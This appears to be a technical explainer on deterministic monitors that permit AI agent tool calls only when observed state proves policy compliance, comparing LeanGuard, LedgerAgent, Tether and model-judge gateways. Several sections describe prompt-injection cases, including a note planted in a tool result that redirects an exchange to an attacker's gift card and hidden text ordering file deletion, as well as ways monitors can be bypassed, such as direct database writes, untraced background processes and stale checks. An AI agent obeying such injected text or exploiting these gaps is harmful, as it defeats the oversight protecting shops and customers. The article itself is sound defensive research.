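# Constraining AI agent tool calls to actions provably permitted by observed state

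## What does it mean for observed state to permit a tool call?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on other software, for example by issuing refunds, changing bookings or running commands. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. The program around the model then carries out the request. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the usual cycle. The agent sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. If the model answers with a call, the agent runs it and sends back the result. This repeats until the model has what it needs to finish.

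A monitor is a component outside the model that checks each proposed tool call before it runs and either allows or refuses it. The calls read and change the state of an outside system, such as a shop's order database. A strict monitor allows a call only when the facts it has recorded about that system, called the observed state, prove that the rules permit the call.

A tool call can be well formed without being permitted by observed state. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction and describes a monitor built in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. For example, a request to cancel a flight can name a real flight and fill in every field correctly, yet still break the airline's rules because the plane has already left. Detecting this requires checking the flight's status, because the request doesn't include it.

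### Order 17

Take a shop whose support agent has a refund tool. A customer paid $120 for order 17 and now asks for $80 back. The shop allows a refund only if:

1. the order belongs to the customer who is asking;
2. the carrier has delivered it;
3. all refunds on the order, counting the new one, come to no more than the customer paid.

Each of these is a rule, and together the rules form the shop's refund policy. They are also the call's precondition, which is what must be true of the state before the tool may run.

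Suppose the agent proposes the $80 refund straight away. The monitor refuses it because, although the customer has signed in and the monitor has a trusted record of who is asking, it has recorded nothing about order 17. The order could belong to somebody else or still be in transit. The shop could already have refunded $60, in which case another $80 would bring the total to $140. The customer has typed that the parcel arrived on Tuesday, but the monitor gives that sentence no weight, even if the model treats it as true. In LeanGuard, the program hosting the agent likewise treats the proposed call as untrusted data and takes its own snapshot of the backend, so the model cannot satisfy a rule by asserting that it holds.

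The agent then looks up the payment record, and the monitor records the result: order 17 belongs to this customer, who paid $120 and has had no refunds. That settles ownership and the total, since 0 + 80 is less than 120. But delivery status sits in the carrier's system and nobody has read it yet, so the monitor refuses again. Only after a further lookup returns "delivered" does the refund go through. (How a monitor gathers such readings, and how soon they go out of date, is a problem of its own.)

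### Every possible state, or just one

The reasoning behind those refusals has a compact form. Let *K* be the set of possible states: all the states of the outside system that fit everything the monitor has observed so far. Before any lookup, *K* is huge. Each observation strikes out the states that conflict with it. The monitor then applies this test:

> Permit a call only if its precondition holds in **every** state in *K*.

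A call that passes is provably permitted. A weaker test permits a call if its precondition holds in at least one state in *K*, meaning that nothing observed so far rules the precondition out. People use this weaker test all the time, and it works well enough for most purposes. Here is how the two tests compare on the $80 refund.

| What the monitor has recorded about order 17 | States left in *K* | Holds in some state? | Holds in every state? |
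|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any owner, any payment, any delivery status | Yes | No |
| Owner, $120 paid, no refunds | Delivered or not delivered | Yes | No |
| The same, plus "delivered" | Delivered | Yes | Yes |
| The same, plus "in transit" | Not delivered | No | No |

The tests give different results until someone reads the delivery status. In the second row, the weaker test would allow the refund, and if the parcel is on a truck, the shop will have refunded an order it should not have. After the reading, the precondition is either true in every state left in *K* or false in every one, so the tests give the same result.

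A call can pass the stronger test even when the monitor has incomplete information. *K* can contain millions of states that differ in facts irrelevant to the refund, such as the parcel's weight or other people's orders. Even a relevant fact can be known imprecisely. If the records show only that earlier refunds on order 17 came to at most $40, the worst state in *K* gives a total of $40 + $80 = $120, which is within the limit, so the call is provably permitted. If the records show only that they came to at most $50, *K* includes a state where the total is $130, and the monitor must refuse even though the earlier refunds may actually have been zero.

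The test will reject some calls that would have done no harm. A refusal means only that the evidence so far does not show that the call is allowed. The agent can often resolve this easily by reading the missing fact and proposing the call again.

The formula breaks down when trusted records contradict each other. Suppose one record lists order 17 as delivered and another lists it as still in the warehouse. No state fits both, so *K* is empty and any precondition holds trivially in every state in *K*. A monitor that applied the test literally would then permit every call. The monitor has to be fail-closed, which means that it refuses whenever evidence is missing or the check itself fails.

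Missing data can cause the same problem and is harder to notice. Suppose a fourth rule requires that the order have no open payment dispute. If the lookup for disputes times out and the program treats "nothing found" as "no dispute", the refund passes because of an error. LeanGuard distinguishes a failed evaluation from a condition that evaluates to false, and admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

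Some systems use rules about the order of calls to force a lookup. *Soteria* (2026), which combines formally verified planning with runtime enforcement, gives an example in which every call that cancels a reservation must come after a call that reads the same reservation. Such a rule ensures that the agent has looked, but by itself it does not depend on what the agent found. An agent that read order 17, got "in transit" back, and refunded it anyway would satisfy a read-first rule but fail the test over *K*.

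### Older roots

The practice of placing a monitor between an untrusted program and the resources it requests comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for a US Air Force panel, examined machines shared by people with different clearances, any of whom might be hostile and able to write programs. The panel doubted that testing alone could settle whether such a machine was secure. Every known team that had tried to break into one had succeeded, and the panel argued that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

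The lasting idea from this period is the reference monitor: a mechanism that every access must pass through, that users cannot tamper with, and that people can inspect closely enough to verify. An agent that has just read a malicious email is in much the same position as Anderson's hostile user. What the refund adds is that identity and clearance do not settle the answer, since it also turns on what has happened to the order. (Stateful firewalls, which judge network packets by a record of the connections they have seen, are another relative.)

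The test over *K* comes from logic. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, objected that planning programs in artificial intelligence assumed complete knowledge of their surroundings. Many treated a statement as false if they could not infer that it was true, which is the mistake in the timed-out dispute lookup. Moore built on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's analysis of knowledge, in which someone knows that P exactly when P is true in every possible world compatible with what they know. The rule above applies this definition with the monitor as the knower and the precondition as P.

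Moore also used litmus paper to explain how an action can produce knowledge. A chemist who infers from the paper's color whether a solution is acid must also know that the test took place and how the color depends on acidity. Reading order 17 has the same structure. The monitor receives a database reply containing the word "delivered", which is evidence only given some understanding of how the carrier's entries are made.

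Moore's main thesis was instead that an agent must know which action to take. For example, someone who wants to open a safe by dialing its combination needs to know the number. A monitor, by contrast, is given the fully specified action but may lack knowledge that its precondition holds.

*Knowledge, action, and the frame problem* (Scherl and Levesque, 2003) developed this approach within the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. *Knowledge Equivalence in Combined Action Theories* (Petrick and Levesque, 2002) summarizes the account, which goes back to a 1993 version. An ordinary action replaces each possible state with the state the action would produce from it. A sensing action also removes the states that differ from the real one on the sensed fact. For order 17, reading the delivery status removes the states in which the parcel is still on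 the truck. Once the refund has gone through, it changes every remaining state from $0 refunded to $80 refunded, and a second identical request fails because $160 is more than $120. If no reliable report shows whether the refund took effect, *K* must keep both the states with the refund and those without it, which makes it much harder to prove that later calls are permitted.

Petrick and Levesque are mainly concerned with the amount of computation. With *n* facts that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ states to check, so thirty facts can give about a billion. A scheme that needs less computation, which they credit to Demolombe and Pozos Parra, stores only whether each fact is known true or known false. Petrick and Levesque prove that under certain restrictions the two schemes agree on a rich class of statements. However, the simpler scheme cannot represent knowing that one of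 two facts is true without knowing which.

LeanGuard is closer to the scheme that needs less computation. It evaluates its rules on a snapshot instead of enumerating states, and denies the call if data it needs is missing. Suppose the shop also refunded parcels that the carrier had lost, and the carrier's record for order 17 showed only that the shipment was closed, which could mean delivered or lost. The amended rule would hold in every possible state, yet a monitor that required the exact status would still deny the refund. This error is on the safe side, because with accurate data such a monitor never permits a call that the test over *K* would deny.

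### Allowlists and model judges

Most checks on agents that companies can buy today don't test whether observed state permits a call. The simplest is a fixed allowlist of what an agent may use. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* includes a step of this type, in which access policies allow each agent's identity to use registered destinations. Other products also check the contents of the call. Amazon Web Services offers a gateway that intercepts each agent action and evaluates conditions on the user's identity and roles, the scope of their credentials, and the tool's arguments, such as amounts. All of these checks are deterministic and run outside the agent, as they should. But a rule that caps refunds at $100 allows an $80 refund whether the parcel has been delivered or is still in transit, and allows the same refund again a minute later.

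*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, also distinguishes gates that inspect the environment's current state from gates that apply a fixed list of rules. Inspecting state can be simple. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are small Python functions that compare a call's arguments with the database before the call runs. On a benchmark whose tools would otherwise have carried out forbidden calls, these checks could also raise agents' task completion rate, because one wrong write can make a task impossible to complete.

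The other common design uses a language model to decide whether to permit a call. In Google's semantic governance policies, for example, which were in preview in November 2026, an administrator writes rules in plain English. A gateway intercepts each call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to a policy engine, along with the rules and the chat history. There, a language model checks the call against both the rules and the user's request, then allows or denies it. By default, a call must pass both checks.

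One of Google Cloud's sample rules accepts refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less. The request on order 17 is for exactly $80, so it meets the rule whether or not the order was delivered. The shop could add a rule about delivery, but the inputs that Google lists for a verdict are the user's prompt, the rules, the available tools, the chat history and the proposed calls, not an order database. The judge would have to get the delivery status from the conversation, perhaps from an earlier lookup by the agent or from the customer's account of Tuesday. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* quotes a Google engineer, Deepti Sehrawat, who advises customers to put facts that a policy depends on into the agent's instructions. Sehrawat also warns that the verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic model. The same refund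 on the same evidence might therefore pass one day and fail the next, which cannot happen with a deterministic check over recorded facts.

Sankar and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, review finished episodes for policy breaches, then audited the 88 episodes it flagged in one arm of the experiment. Some of its judgments ignored trusted evidence. For example, it flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that the monitor had allowed because the line was abroad. Qwen3.8-27B is fairly small and was grading after the event, so these errors tell us little about how often Google's judge is wrong. The audit also counted against the formal policy, because other flags concerned requirements the policy did not contain.

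That last point is the strongest argument for a model judge. In one of Google's examples, an agent reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. It is not obvious how to write that reason as a condition on the state of a file store. Google presents its policies as an addition to access controls, and a shop could sensibly use both a judge to check intent and a monitor to check order status.

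### What the proof depends on

A claim that a call is "provably" permitted should specify what the proof relies on. LeanGuard's central theorem is that whenever the monitor returns "allow", the call, the evidence and the history (the monitor's record of earlier events) satisfy the policy as written. Concluding from this that the agent cannot make a refund the shop forbids requires further assumptions, which Sankar and colleagues state openly.

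The policy has to be right. If the shop meant to exclude gift cards from refunds but left that out of the policy, the monitor will correctly prove that a gift card refund is permitted. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the parts of their benchmark's policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them by hand. The proofs do not catch errors made at that stage.

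The observations must also be accurate. In Moore's logic, it is an axiom that whatever someone knows is true, so the actual world is always among the possible worlds compatible with their knowledge. A monitor has no such guarantee. If a driver scans order 17 as delivered while it is still on the truck, the true state is no longer in *K*, and even a correct proof about every state in *K* doesn't cover the true state. Human approvals raise the same issue. *Agenra* (2026), another monitor with a core verified in Lean, checks that a reviewer's approval exists and that the call uses it up, but assumes that the reviewer judged correctly.

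Finally, every action with an effect has to pass through the monitor, a condition known as complete mediation. If the support agent can also run arbitrary database commands, it can write the refund into the table directly, and the proof about the refund tool won't prevent it. Ordinary features can also create gaps. Google's policy engine, for example, does not evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece. LeanGuard addresses part of the problem by refusing any tool whose effects it cannot determine, such as a general shell command. In tests with simulated attacks, such tools accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped.

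## Where does the observed state come from, and when is it out of date?

The monitor allowed the refund on order 17 once it had recorded who owned the order, how much the shop had already refunded, and whether the carrier had delivered it. A monitor can take such facts from the results of the agent's earlier lookups, or it can read the live system when it decides. If a tool's effects are hard to predict, the monitor can also trace what a command does inside the computer. In each case, something else may change the state before the call takes effect.

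### Keeping the results of earlier lookups

In an ordinary agent, lookup results sit in the model's prompt, mixed in with the customer's messages and the company's policy. The model has to find the relevant ones again every time it acts. Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *LedgerAgent*, copy them into a separate store, the ledger, and check proposed calls against it. The system works as follows:

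1. When a lookup succeeds, ordinary code files the returned record at a fixed address that depends on the tool, such as `orders.1234`. The record is typed, meaning that its fields have known names and kinds of value.
2. Before each turn, the code prints the whole ledger into the model's prompt.
3. If the model proposes a call that would change something, a gate evaluates the company's rules on the call and the ledger. Lookups need no check.
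4. The gate returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" runs the call unchanged. "Revise" removes the call and tells the model which rule it broke, so that the model can try again. "Block" refuses the requested action.

In one test conversation, a customer asked for a tablet to be refunded to a Mastercard, and the agent agreed. The ledger showed that the customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate returned "revise", the customer accepted the gift card, and the second call went through. In another conversation, a customer demanded to cancel an uninsured basic economy ticket well after the 24-hour window for free cancellation. No change to the call could have made it acceptable, so the gate returned "block".

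Only successful lookups update the ledger's records, not failed calls or the replies to successful writes. After a refund, the agent has to read the order again before the ledger shows the new total. In the logical account, by contrast, the monitor works out the effect of each action and updates every possible state. Uddin and colleagues' approach avoids recording an effect that never happened, but it leaves the old value in place until the next lookup. If a rule on total refunds used only the stored record for order 17, that record would still show $0 refunded after the first $80, and the rule would allow a second $80. LedgerAgent also logs the writes it has allowed, and some of its rules guard against loops, so it has other ways to catch a simple repeat.

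When evidence is missing, the gate is also weaker than the test over every possible state. If a rule requires explicit evidence that the ledger lacks, the gate returns "revise". Under other rules, it does not count missing evidence as a violation. Suppose the shop wrote its delivery rule as "refuse if the record shows the parcel in transit". The refund would pass before anyone had read the delivery status, although the parcel might well be in transit. Whether LedgerAgent requires proof therefore depends on how the developer phrased each rule.

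Uddin and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service conversations, mostly from the τ²-bench benchmark. With three models, average success over four domains rose by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points on a single trial, and by 5.6 to 8.3 points when the model had to pass all four trials of a task. Some of the largest gains were in retail, where MiniMax M2.5's single-trial success rose from 33.6% to 58.1%.

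In telecom, by contrast, single-trial success fell for all three models. Both the agent and the simulated user can change the shared state in this domain. The user can alter a phone setting, for example.

| Model, telecom tasks | One trial: ordinary agent | One trial: LedgerAgent | All four trials: ordinary agent | All four trials: LedgerAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 71.9% | 64.0% |
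| GLM-5 | 80.3% | 75.9% | 50.9% | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 81.8% | 74.8% | 53.5% | 58.8% |

Uddin and colleagues do not explain the fall. In their error analysis, 98.7% of LedgerAgent's telecom failures were missed actions, typically a permission the agent never granted or a transfer it never made. But the analysis covers only failures with the ledger, so we can't tell from it what changed relative to the ordinary agent.

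### Showing the state or enforcing it

LedgerAgent both shows the model its state and enforces rules on it, so it is hard to know which part helps. The telehealth results hint that showing the state helps on its own, because Uddin and colleagues wrote no gate rules for that domain and single-trial success still rose by 7.5 to 10 points, though on only 20 tasks.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports an experiment designed to separate the two. An agent manages a procurement project of ten steps over a conversation of 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step without asking for it again. An episode counts as a success only if the agent carries out every eligible requested step exactly once, honors any explicit order to redo one, and does nothing else. The model and the episodes stay the same, and only the way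 the project's state reaches the agent varies. These are the success rates for one model, Qwen3-235B, over 128 episodes in each condition:

| How the state reaches the agent | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the conversation so far | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| An accurate checklist, shown every turn | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 0.84 | 0.88 |
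| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses violations | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The checklist result is surprising because the agent failed almost half the time even though the information was complete and correct.

In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned it again under a new work order number. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but obtained the certificate again.

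A program with no memory that attempted every requested step would score 0.99 behind this gate, so the 0.98 measures the quality of the gate's state more than the agent's behavior. Reasoning also closes most of the gap between the conditions, leaving no statistically significant difference between the last two rows.

Enforcement is also the condition that wrong state harms most directly, because the agent cannot get around a mistaken refusal. When the experimenters corrupted the gate's record at random, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with about 0.8 errors per episode, to 0.41 with 1.9, and to 0.06 with 6.5. The gate also relies on a language model to match each request to a step. When another model rephrased the requests, about 2% of the matches were wrong, and success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 because one wrong match can ruin a long episode.

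Results on outside benchmarks were mixed. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a gate raised a model's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54, but showing the model the state without enforcing it raised the rate to 0.52. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognize from free text when it is time to act, the score was 0.77 with the record shown and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. A smaller model did worse behind a gate that enforced such judgments (0.55) than with no help (0.63). So enforcement makes sense where recorded facts settle the question, as with a delivery status, and much less where someone has to interpret a message.

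### Reading the live system

A monitor can avoid relying on old lookups by reading the database itself when a call arrives, as Sankar and colleagues do in LeanGuard.

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* show that live reading can help even with little machinery. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, the cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, even for a ticket that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. With a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. *Reason Less, Verify More* puts four read-only gates in front of the tools to check cancellation eligibility, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before writing to it.

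With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials. A repeat with 750 new trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The larger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, which suggests that stronger models also attempt forbidden writes, but nobody repeated that run, and the confidence interval for the gain nearly reaches zero.

The benefit of reading the database is clear in one task, where the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. Because the gate reads the database, the user's story didn't affect it, just as the customer's claim about Tuesday didn't affect the refund monitor.

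Some gates did not help even with fresh data. The cancellation gate rejected 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. The baggage gate rejected 42 calls, 40 of which the benchmark's reference solution makes. Adding gates brought no gain in the retail domain, where the tools already enforce many of their own conditions.

These gates fail open, so if one crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids new false refusals in an experiment about task success, but a monitor can't fail open if it is to guarantee that only provably permitted calls run.

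Live reading works for files as well as customer records. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a coding agent's next command fits its workspace, meaning the files and installed software the agent is working with. Suppose the agent wants to run a script that imports `DVC` from a package called `dvc`. StateMirror extracts two conditions from the code, that the package exists and that it defines `DVC`, then inspects the files without running anything. If the package exists but doesn't define `DVC`, StateMirror warns the agent that the name is missing.

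On 2,508 actions labeled by experts, 94.0% of StateMirror's warnings were correct, and it caught 72.2% of the faulty actions. Half the checks took 1.5 milliseconds or less. When Shan and colleagues instead flagged every action from which they could extract a condition, without looking at the workspace, they caught 97.9% of the faulty actions, but only 57.9% of the warnings were correct. Most of the precision therefore comes from reading the actual state.

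StateMirror is meant to save effort, and it tests whether a command can work rather than whether a rule permits it. When it cannot tell whether a condition holds, it lets the command through. In a live test on 79 tasks where it had found a problem, blocking the faulty command cut the agent's running time by 15.8% and its token use (tokens are the units of text that models process) by 11.8%. The agent solved 48 tasks either way. Letting uncertain cases pass is reasonable here because a mistake usually results only in a failed command, but the same default would be a poor fit for refunds.

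### Tracing what a command does

Both approaches so far assume that the monitor can determine a call's effects from the call alone. A refund tool refunds money, but a shell command can start a script that reads a dozen files and contacts a server, and little of that may be visible in the command.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three commands. A company wants to keep its server inventory private but let the agent upload harmless status reports to an outside site.

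1. The agent uploads `report.txt`. Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the private inventory into `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, because the data stays on the machine.
3. The agent runs the upload command from step 1 again, character for character. Tether refuses it.

Unlike a fixed list of permitted commands, Tether can treat steps 1 and 3 differently, because it keeps a sensitivity label for each file and updates it as data moves. The copy in step 2 changes the label on `report.txt` from public to sensitive, and the upload rule accepts only public files. Copying the inventory through several temporary files doesn't get around the rule, because Tether labels each copy sensitive too.

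Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system, where changes don't touch the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request until the policy allows it. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

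If a script reads a private file and then writes another file, the trace of its system calls doesn't show whether any private data ended up in the output. Tether assumes that it did. This is much like the test over every possible state, because uploading the new file counts as safe only if it would be safe whether or not the file contains private data. The assumption causes some false alarms. An agent that searches the whole disk for a word opens private files along the way, and Tether may then refuse the agent's later actions even if the agent never used the contents of those files.

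Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). A language model judge, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the judge Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs.

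The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes attacks through databases or background processes, and attacks such as malicious edits to files the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so the result is less informative about new kinds of task.

Tether's labels can also go out of date. Its tracing stops when the main command ends, so a process left running in the background could copy private data without any label changing. A policy can prevent this by refusing commands that start such processes, but this also blocks some legitimate work.

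### When the state changes before the call runs

Suppose the monitor reads that the shop has refunded nothing on order 17 and approves the agent's $80 refund. Before that refund runs, a human colleague refunds $60 on the same order. The agent's refund then goes through, bringing the total to $140 on a $120 order, even though the monitor's reading was accurate and its reasoning correct.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can be stated in terms of *K*, the set of possible states. If the monitor takes a reading at time *t* and the call takes effect at a later time *u*, the set that matters is

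> *K*ᵤ = all states that some state in *K*ₜ could have turned into between *t* and *u*.

A reading removes states from *K*, but some of them must be added back as time passes, depending on what other people and programs can do in the meantime. The proof that the refund is permitted must hold over this larger set. The delay barely affects some facts, such as the amount the customer originally paid, but the amount refunded might change in the next second.

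The gap between observation and action is longest when an agent relies on its own earlier lookup. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a value stays in the agent's context as it was first read, and the model keeps using it after the outside system has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software, each requiring at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call depended on something read earlier still being true. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same problem over a shorter gap, since a web page can change between a browser agent's look and its click.

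One remedy is to shorten the gap between checking the state and acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tools into single operations, so the model no longer had to read the first result before requesting the second step. In their messaging environment, this cut the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The state is then much less likely to change by chance between the steps, but an attacker who can time a change precisely can still exploit the gap.

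In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured what it takes to close the gap completely. They implemented sixteen operations on a real database, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, and had a second program change the data at the worst possible moment. Some changes made the pending action unsafe, while others, such as an added audit note, were harmless.

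| Protection | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Read and check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Write only if this record's version has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the required facts still hold | 0% | 0% |

When the state changed between the check and the write, a separate check was no better than no check at all. With more natural timing, a separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while writing without any check was unsafe in up to 66% of attempts in a busy setting. A fresh read is therefore a large improvement in ordinary use, but it doesn't prove that the write is permitted, because the state can still change before the write happens.

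#### Version numbers

A version number goes up each time a record changes. The monitor reads that order 17 is at version 5 and sends the refund with the condition that the version is still 5. If the colleague's $60 refund has raised it to 6, the database rejects the write. Similarly, an HTTP standard edited by Fielding lets a client attach a precondition to a change so that it doesn't accidentally overwrite somebody else's.

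Recent systems apply version checks to groups of agents working on shared files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) requires every write to include the version the agent expects. If the write is rejected, the agent receives the current contents and a list of what has changed. In *S-Bus* (2026), a write to one record also fails if another record the agent read has since changed.

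The monitor has to supply the version number itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes a change had brought the record to exactly that number, so the check passed. When the surrounding software remembered the version from its own read, no unsafe writes occurred in the same tests.

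#### Conditional writes

Version checks refuse a lot of good work, because a corrected phone number raises the version just as a refund does. The alternative is to put the required facts into the write itself. For order 17, the shop's database could run this command:

```
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 80
WHERE id = 17
  AND customer_id = 204
  AND refunded + 80 <= paid;
```

The database tests the conditions and makes the change as one operation, so the colleague's refund must happen either before the test or after the change. If it happens before, 60 + 80 exceeds 120 and the database makes no change. If the customer has only corrected a phone number, the agent's refund goes through.

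A conditional write checks only the conditions written into the command. Zheng and colleagues tested five further hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, and the conditional write let all five through. The version check stopped the three that changed the record itself but missed the two in which the relevant fact was in another table.

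Adding the missing fact to the command is not always enough. In one test, the agent was allowed to delete a file only if nothing else referred to it, and another program added a reference to the file in a different table. A deletion that also checked that table caught references already saved, but in all 100 trials it missed one that the other program was still saving. No unsafe deletions occurred once both programs had to take the same lock, which forces one to wait for the other. The typical deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

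#### After a refusal

After a refused write, the agent has to decide what to do next, and the content of the refusal message affects its choice. Zheng and colleagues studied cases where retrying would always have been unsafe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they were shown the current record instead, to 5.2% when they were also told that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which one. These were all small open models, so larger ones may well need less help. The monitor would have refused the retries anyway, but each one wastes time.

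#### Facts held by someone else

The command above leaves out one condition for order 17, that the carrier must have delivered the parcel. That fact is in the carrier's system, so the shop's database cannot lock it or test it as part of a write. Zheng and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, in which a separate service confirmed the agent's authorization just before the write. When the authorization was withdrawn between the two steps, the write still went ahead, and 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. They suggest tying the outside decision to the write, for example with a token that the database validates as it makes the change.

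A carrier is unlikely to offer that to every shop. The risk of relying on out-of-date state is small for deliveries, because a parcel marked as delivered rarely loses that status, although a driver might correct a mistaken scan. The risk is greater for a rule against refunding orders with an open payment dispute, since a customer can open a dispute at any time. If the bank holds the dispute records, the shop can read them as late as possible, but it cannot prove that no dispute exists when the refund runs.

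## How is a call proved to be permitted before it runs?

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that LeanGuard's checking program is correct for every policy and every situation it could face. The monitor therefore only has to run the program on each call, without constructing a new proof. If the program returns "allow", that result and the general theorem together prove that the call satisfies the rules.

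A single evaluation can determine whether a call is permitted in every possible state because the rules refer to only a limited number of facts. If the monitor's readings are accurate and include all of those facts, the facts are the same in every state in *K*, so evaluating the rules gives the same result in each one.

### From proposal to dispatch

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the process with an exchange in an online shop. The agent has read a tool result into which an attacker has inserted a note. According to the note, the customer has already approved the exchange, and the price difference should go on a gift card that belongs to the attacker. Without a guard, the agent follows the note. With LeanGuard, the call goes through these steps:

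1. The agent proposes the exchange as an ordinary tool call, and the program hosting the agent intercepts it.
2. An adapter, which is trusted code written for this shop, takes a snapshot of the live database. It extracts the facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. It also gives the snapshot a revision, a short code computed from the part of the database on which the decision depends.
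3. LeanGuard evaluates the rules on the call, the snapshot and the history. Two conditions fail, because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the gift card isn't on the account. LeanGuard refuses the call and can tell the agent which rules failed, with a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".
4. The agent asks, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the agent proposes the exchange again. LeanGuard takes a new snapshot, and this time every condition holds.
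5. LeanGuard records the call in its history before running the tool, so that a single-use operation cannot run twice while its outcome is unknown. Afterward it records the outcome.

The attacker's note fails because text inside a tool result never counts as evidence. The model reads that text, but the rules depend only on the fields that the adapter takes from the database and the events that the monitor itself has recorded. A customer, a supplier or an attacker could have written anything in a free-text field, so a sentence there claiming approval has no more weight than the same claim from the model. An honest note from a colleague ("customer phoned, happy with the swap") doesn't count either, so the shop would have to give the colleague some way to enter the approval as a proper record.

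### Tying an approval to one action

LeanGuard's host program ties each customer confirmation to a specific proposal, because a vague note that "the customer said yes" would be easy to misuse. The proposal fixes the action, its arguments, the record it affects, the revision of the state, and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches all of these, the customer has not revoked it, and no earlier call has used it.

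Suppose the customer confirms an $80 refund on order 17 to the original card. The agent can't use that confirmation to refund $85, to refund order 18, or to send a second $80. If a colleague refunds $10 on order 17 before the agent acts, the revision changes and the agent has to ask again. An edit to an unrelated record need not change the revision, because the revision covers only the state that matters for authorization.

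The proof establishes that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but it doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation. In the experiments on customer service tasks, a separate model call stood in for the trusted screen and decided from the dialogue whether the customer had agreed. It made some mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's limit on a payment. A real screen with a button would avoid most such errors but would interrupt the customer more often.

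### The admission rule

LeanGuard's policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit puts an action in a class that agents may perform. A requirement adds a condition, such as the customer owning the order. A forbid rules an action out altogether. Let *c* be everything the decision depends on: the proposed call, the facts from the snapshot, and the history. Then:

> *D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ ⋁ *p*(*c*) ∧ ⋀ *r*(*c*) ∧ ⋀ ¬*f*(*c*) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

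Here *p*, *r* and *f* range over the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. In words, LeanGuard allows the call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no relevant part of the policy fails to evaluate.

If nobody has written a permit for a tool, the first part is false and LeanGuard refuses the call by default. A broad permit can't override an unmet requirement, because every part must be true.

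The last part, ErrorFree, prevents a refund from passing because of an error, such as the timed-out dispute lookup. Without ErrorFree, the failed lookup could make a forbid rule on disputed orders evaluate to false, which would make the rule's negation true.

The policies for the three customer service domains in the experiments are fairly short. They consist of 45 rules for 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean. Almost all the rules are requirements.

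### Rules about earlier events

Some requirements concern what has already happened. LeanGuard expresses them with three operators that look back over the history. Suppose the history so far is:

1. The customer signs in.
2. The agent reads order 17.
3. The agent reads order 18.

The agent now proposes a refund on order 17.

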